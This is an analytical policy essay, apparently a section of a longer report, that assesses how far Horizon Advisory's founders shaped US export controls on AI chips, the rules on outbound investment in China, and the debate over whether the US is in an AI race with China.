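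American officials often cannot predict which Chinese buyer will pass a technology to the military, and the damage would be serious if one did. That is enough to justify sector-based controls on advanced AI chips, but the case is much weaker for cheap components with thousands of civilian uses. The stronger claim that no line exists between civilian and military technology would justify controlling both, which is a good reason not to base policy on it.

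### The controls in December 2026

The US government has both tightened and loosened export controls since the committee's report. In September 2025 BIS extended its export restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, but it later suspended the rule for a year. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the stakes are added together, so a joint venture would fall under the rule if two listed companies each owned 30 percent. The rule was still an entity-based control, but it would have made it harder for listed companies to avoid restrictions by trading through subsidiaries.

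In November 2025, BIS suspended the affiliates rule, the kind of rule the committee had asked for in 2023, for a year as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China extended several of its own suspensions by two months, including its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations. Whether the affiliates rule returns now depends more on trade negotiations than on research into Chinese companies.

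A second measure comes closer to the founders' approach. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced computing items used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could rent them abroad. The rule applies based on the technology and the customer's nationality, so BIS does not have to blacklist each customer first.

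The remote-access rule closely matches the committee's report, which had called for limits on remote access to controlled technology. But the founders' 2023 statement proposed neither a remote-access rule nor an affiliates rule, so these measures are not evidence that officials followed it. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the remote-access rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and credited no outside research.

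Critics worry that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. *Noteworthy* (2024), a commentary on the committee's report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, warned that cutting China off from advanced chips was creating "a strong incentive" for it to push into older ones. This is a particular problem for Horizon Advisory, which considers market share in older chips a main source of Chinese leverage. The committee proposed import duties on older chips. CNAS agreed that Chinese dominance was a danger but questioned whether duties would reduce China's share or mostly make electronics more expensive for Americans.

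Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. The Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) argues that China seeks control of the "full AI stack", from chipmaking to finished applications. CXMT's history fits this view, because the company received its state money and began mass production before the October 2022 controls.

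But the controls can still direct more money and customers towards a goal that predates them. Controls on finished chips push Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers, while controls on equipment make it harder for those suppliers to improve. The first effect is probably stronger for older chips, where China can already make much of what it needs, and the second for the most advanced ones. By August 2026 CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to Evertiq. The controls did not stop it from growing, but its rise does not show whether it would have grown faster or slower without them.

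## American investment in Chinese technology and the debate over an AI race

Export controls limit what American companies sell to China, but they don't stop American investors from funding Chinese competitors. Horizon Advisory's founders argued for limits on this investment in 2021, and the US government has since imposed some. But members of Congress had been proposing such limits since 2016. The founders' more original concern, Chinese money in American funds, has had less visible effect on policy. Unlike much of Washington, the founders think the United States is wrong to treat its AI contest with China as a race.

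### American money in Chinese companies

In testimony to the USCC in March 2021, given under FDD's name, Picarsic (2021) said that ordinary Americans were helping to finance military-civil fusion through their retirement savings. His best example was Lier Chemical, a Chinese pesticide maker whose shares a Vanguard emerging-markets fund held. Lier's controlling shareholder belonged to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, a key research body in China's nuclear weapons programme. The academy was on the Entity List, so Americans needed a licence to sell it certain equipment. But neither the academy nor Lier was on the Pentagon's list of military companies, and Americans could own part of Lier without knowing it.

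The example shows how easily a chain of ownership can make a blacklist ineffective. It is weaker evidence that American savers were paying for weapons, because a fund that buys existing shares on an exchange pays the previous shareholder, not the company. Demand for the shares may make it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but one index fund's stake in a pesticide maker probably makes very little difference.

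Private investment is a bigger concern, because a venture capital firm usually gives a company new money, along with advice and contacts. Picarsic said IDG Capital, whose backers included American foundations and Texas public pension funds, had invested in and alongside contributors to military-civil fusion. One of his examples was ASR Microelectronics, a chip company that also had money from a Shanghai state investor. The state investor ran a government guidance fund, a pool of state money for industrial policy. Picarsic acknowledged that public records did not make clear whether the state investor's money for ASR had come from that fund.

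He proposed fairly narrow restrictions that would apply where American capital "directly supports" military results, beginning with the research organisations and systems integrators that adapt civilian technology for military use. He also credited a framework that Senator Robert Casey had put forward in a 2020 bill.

Two months later the founders published *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion*, again under FDD's name. Most of the paper concerns Chinese companies operating in the United States. The Pentagon had identified 44 of them with military ties, which the founders called "just the tip of the iceberg", according to FDD's press release (2021). They named others, but they thought any list would have gaps. They wanted the Pentagon to rank companies by their role in military-civil fusion and by America's vulnerability to them, rather than rely on a longer list, and they wanted other agencies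 to act on the results.

The founders cited as a template Executive Order 13959 of November 2020, which barred Americans from trading shares in companies on the Pentagon's list. President Biden replaced the core of that order on 3 June 2021, a week after FDD announced the paper. He moved responsibility for the list to the Treasury and extended the ban to surveillance technology. A week is too short for the paper to have prompted the new order, and the founders were asking the government to improve a policy it already had.

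### Chinese money in American funds

FDD's *The Weaponization of Capital* (2022), also by the two founders, is about Chinese investment in American venture capital and private equity funds. The founders estimated that over ten years Chinese investors had put more than $7.4 billion into these funds as limited partners, who supply capital but do not manage the fund. They called this a low-end figure, but it is small compared with the $3 trillion that, by the memo's account, private equity and venture capital funds managed in 2018.

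The founders worry mainly about the information Beijing could gather through investment funds. Limited partners often receive regular reports on the companies in a fund's portfolio. China Investment Corporation, a state fund with nearly $1 trillion, had backed private equity funds that made at least 613 investments outside China between 2007 and 2019, 177 of them in American companies. If officials in Beijing combined the reports from many such funds, they could learn which technologies American investors thought promising, and they might know more about some private companies than the US government did.

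This is plausible, but the founders had no example of Beijing doing it. They thought it "all but guaranteed" that the state fund passed information to other parts of the government, but said that what Beijing did with it was "conjecture". They described the vulnerabilities as "largely theoretical". They blamed this lack of evidence on the secrecy of private markets, which is fair and makes disclosure the best supported of their recommendations. The case for blocking investments is weaker because it assumes the harm that disclosure would help to establish.

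The founders' main example of political influence confuses Chinese investment in American funds with American investment in Chinese companies. Sequoia Capital, a leading Silicon Valley venture firm, reportedly lobbied the Trump administration in favour of TikTok, and the founders connect this to Chinese investors in Sequoia's funds. But Sequoia had also invested in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, so it would have had a strong reason to defend TikTok even if all its own investors had been American.

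The founders wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to cover limited-partner stakes. Their claim that these stakes were "not subject to review" was too sweeping. The law firm Buchalter (2026) explains that a 2018 law gave CFIUS power over certain investments that fall short of control, and that the identity of a fund's limited partners can matter. There was still a gap, however, and when Biden issued new guidance to CFIUS in 2022, Picarsic told The China Project that the limited-partner route appeared "completely untouched" (*Under-the-radar private Chinese investments are a blind spot for U.S. regulators*).

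By 2023 the founders wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Their statement to the House Select Committee, published by FDD, proposed that the government presume a fund or company to be at risk if it raised money from sources linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It could rebut this by showing that the sources did not support China's military modernisation. But a small fund would struggle to prove this about a Chinese insurer, so the presumption would often work as a ban.

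Even the disclosure proposal seems to have made little progress. Limited-partner disclosure in private American funds is voluntary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Made in America, funded by China*.

### The rules on investment in China

In the 2023 statement, the founders also supported restrictions on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology, AI and biotechnology. As with export controls, they wanted the US government to restrict whole sectors and to use Beijing's own definition of which sectors were critical. They suggested looking at where China's guidance funds invested to identify Beijing's top priorities.

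Two weeks later, on 9 August 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which covered the first three of these sectors. The Treasury's outbound investment rules carry out the order by banning some deals and requiring investors to report others, without the case-by-case review that CFIUS conducts.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Act left most technical definitions to the Treasury.

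The Treasury proposed those definitions on 22 October 2026, and they are much broader than the current rule's. The proposal uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, but it also covers ordinary AI systems.

| Subject | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Bans investment in developers of systems that meet certain tests of use or training compute; requires reports on some others | Bans investment in Chinese developers of any AI system |
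| Biotechnology | Not covered | Bans investment in a wide range of work, including drug compounds, biofuels and brain-computer interfaces |
| Companies on the Section 1260H list | A listing has no special effect | Bans deals that would otherwise only need reporting |
| Americans who run foreign companies | They must not direct a banned deal | They must also report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct |
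| Publicly traded shares | Exempt | Still largely exempt |

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) predicts that the changes will increase the compliance burden on investors with Chinese holdings. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then, the existing, narrower rule applies.

Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude stock purchases. The stock exemption is a major difference from what Picarsic wanted in 2021. An index fund could therefore still buy shares in a company like Lier under the rule, unless another restriction applied.

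### Did the founders affect the investment rules?

The founders' statement came two weeks before the 2023 order, but it is probably better evidence of what Washington was discussing than of what caused the order. The founders were endorsing "efforts" that had already begun. In June 2023, the law firm Foley & Lardner had reported on the order it expected, including its likely focus on active investments that transfer know-how.

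The idea also predated the founders' work on it. Congress considered outbound restrictions while writing the 2018 law on foreign investment, then weakened or dropped them, partly because of business pressure. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the founders in its history of the policy. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), traces the programme to Biden's order and the COINS Act in its background section.

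Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) credits the House Select Committee on the CCP with catalysing the COINS Act, so the committee is the most likely route for any influence Horizon Advisory had on the act. The committee had quoted Horizon Advisory's founders in December 2023, but on export controls rather than investment. In February 2024 it published an investigation of five American venture firms that had put $3 billion into Chinese AI and chip companies. It then recommended more sector-wide restrictions, as well as limits on investment in companies the government had already flagged for military ties or forced labour. The founders had wanted both measures, but others had wanted them too.

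There is clearer evidence that the committee used other researchers' work. IPVM, which researches the surveillance industry, counted six citations of its work in the February 2024 report. In July 2023, the committee used a report from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, as evidence in letters to venture firms about their Chinese AI deals. It sent those letters eight days before the founders submitted their statement.

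The October 2026 proposal resembles the founders' ideas more closely than any earlier measure. It restricts AI as a whole, adds the biotechnology they listed in 2023 and, as they requested in 2021, gives the Pentagon's list consequences in another department's rules. Yet the 2020 order had already attached an investment ban to that list. Rhodium Group attributes the flat ban on AI to the speed of technical progress, which has made it hard to identify advanced models with any single compute threshold, a reason unrelated to military-civil fusion.

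FDD is still part of the debate. Craig Singleton, another of its senior fellows, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". His comment shows that FDD has access to reporters, but not that the founders shaped the rule.

### The case for narrower rules

Chinese companies can replace American money fairly easily, but they may find it harder to replace the expertise and contacts that come with it. This is the main argument for a narrow rule. The Treasury aimed the 2025 version at investments likely to bring both capital and "intangible benefits". It exempted shares and some limited-partner stakes, partly to avoid harming the wider economy.

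The CSET report found that most investment in Chinese AI companies came from Chinese investors, and that the companies could also raise money elsewhere. Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of US Venture Capital Firms* (2023) notes that the researchers doubted screening would have a "long-term crippling effect" on Chinese AI. They still thought American investment, and the intangible benefits that came with it, deserved more investigation.

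The rule's small caseload is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. Few Americans may have wanted to make such investments, or the rule may have discouraged them. Some investors may also have failed to report, since the department says it has been monitoring deals that may have been banned or not reported.

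The founders' best reply is that companies can restructure to avoid narrow rules. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved its legal home to Singapore, and the Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American firm Benchmark Capital. The 2026 proposal is meant to close this gap by covering companies based on who directs them and where they do most of their business.

For AI, a broad ban is probably easier to defend than a threshold that officials would have to keep revising. The case for a broad ban is weaker in biotechnology. An American who invests in a Chinese cancer drug is not obviously helping the Chinese military, and European drug companies could still make the same investment. Requiring only reports on most biotechnology deals would at least have shown officials where the risks were before they banned anything. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to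 start roughly that way.

### "It isn't racing"

On 23 July 2025, de La Bruyère testified to the Senate small business committee under FDD's name. In her testimony, *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025), she said that China was winning the technology competition "because it isn't racing". She made the founders' usual argument that China leaves invention to others and competes by applying the results.

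The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, the same day. The two documents are closer than their language suggests, since the plan also promotes energy supply, lighter regulation and wider use of AI, and de La Bruyère recommends similar measures. They disagree mainly about how much an early lead is worth. If most of the value of AI comes from applications, a country can let its rival build the best model first and still benefit more. But if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few months could grow into a large one, and "not racing" would be a serious mistake. De La Bruyère does not discuss this possibility.

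She also concedes, in tension with her slogan, that China places selected bets in fields such as materials science where being first can be decisive. She therefore accepts that China races in some fields, which leaves open whether AI is one of them.

Her three main examples are of uneven quality:

- **Solar power** fits best. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical solar cell, and China now holds about 90 percent of the supply chain, by her figure.

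- **5G** fits less well. She says that the United States led in developing the technology and China built it at scale. But Huawei was itself one of the main developers of 5G, along with European companies, so this is partly a case of Chinese invention.

- **DeepSeek**, the Chinese AI company, is the example that matters most for AI policy. She says it "matched the performance of American leaders at a fraction of the price", which leaves Beijing positioned to own the foundation on which others build AI applications.

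### Testing the DeepSeek claim

De La Bruyère gives no benchmark or price for DeepSeek. Her source is a paper that she and Picarsic wrote for the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research group, in February 2025.

"Price" could mean what users pay or what the model cost to build. DeepSeek charged users low prices, but a low price alone does not show how much the service costs to provide. The well-known development figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model. It left out earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget makes DeepSeek look much cheaper than it was.

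The claim that China had "matched" the leaders was reasonable for some tests in early 2025, but it no longer holds. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. De La Bruyère's wider theory is less affected, because following a few months behind at lower cost is roughly what she says China intends to do.

Her conclusion about ownership is harder to defend. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so an American company can run one on its own computers without paying DeepSeek or sending it any data. Developers might still come to depend on future Chinese releases, which would give China some leverage, but much less than it has in solar panels, where a customer who loses the supplier can no longer get the product.

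DeepSeek is also an odd example to use for the claim that China isn't racing, since the company was competing to build leading models. De La Bruyère could answer that it took less risk by following an approach OpenAI had already shown to work. This fairly describes DeepSeek's early success, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek wasn't racing, because most competitors learn from the leader.

### Protecting the market

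De La Bruyère wants the government to shift its focus from protecting American technology to protecting the American market. The government would restrict Chinese companies' investments, joint ventures and technology licensing in the United States, and keep out Chinese components and software that could expose American data. Officials would refuse applications by default. The government would still try to keep technology from China, but mainly in military research and government-funded work.

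This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when the founders asked for broader export controls. It also differs from the approach of the House Select Committee, whose 2026 investigation of chip smuggling concerned American chips reaching China. The two approaches are compatible. If China does profit mainly from selling at scale, losing a large market would hurt it. But Chinese companies could still sell everywhere else. De La Bruyère warns of a world that depends on Chinese systems, and closing the American market would do little to stop other countries from adopting them.

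Her second proposal would make companies choose between the two countries. A business that kept data, research or production in China, invested in Chinese companies or licensed technology with them would lose access to federal contracts and tax credits. She justifies this by claiming that any company operating in China "will serve China's interests". The claim is much too broad, because it applies equally to a shop selling American goods in Shanghai and a laboratory that shares chip designs. She admits there would be short-term costs but does not estimate them.

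In return, the government would help companies to produce at home and give AI companies access to computing power and training data. Two versions of her testimony differ on the terms. In *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025), the version on FDD's website, AI companies would qualify only if they could show that they would protect the data and their technology from China. The version on the Senate committee's website has no such condition. The condition matters a great deal under her own theory, because without it the government would be supporting inventions that China could then copy.
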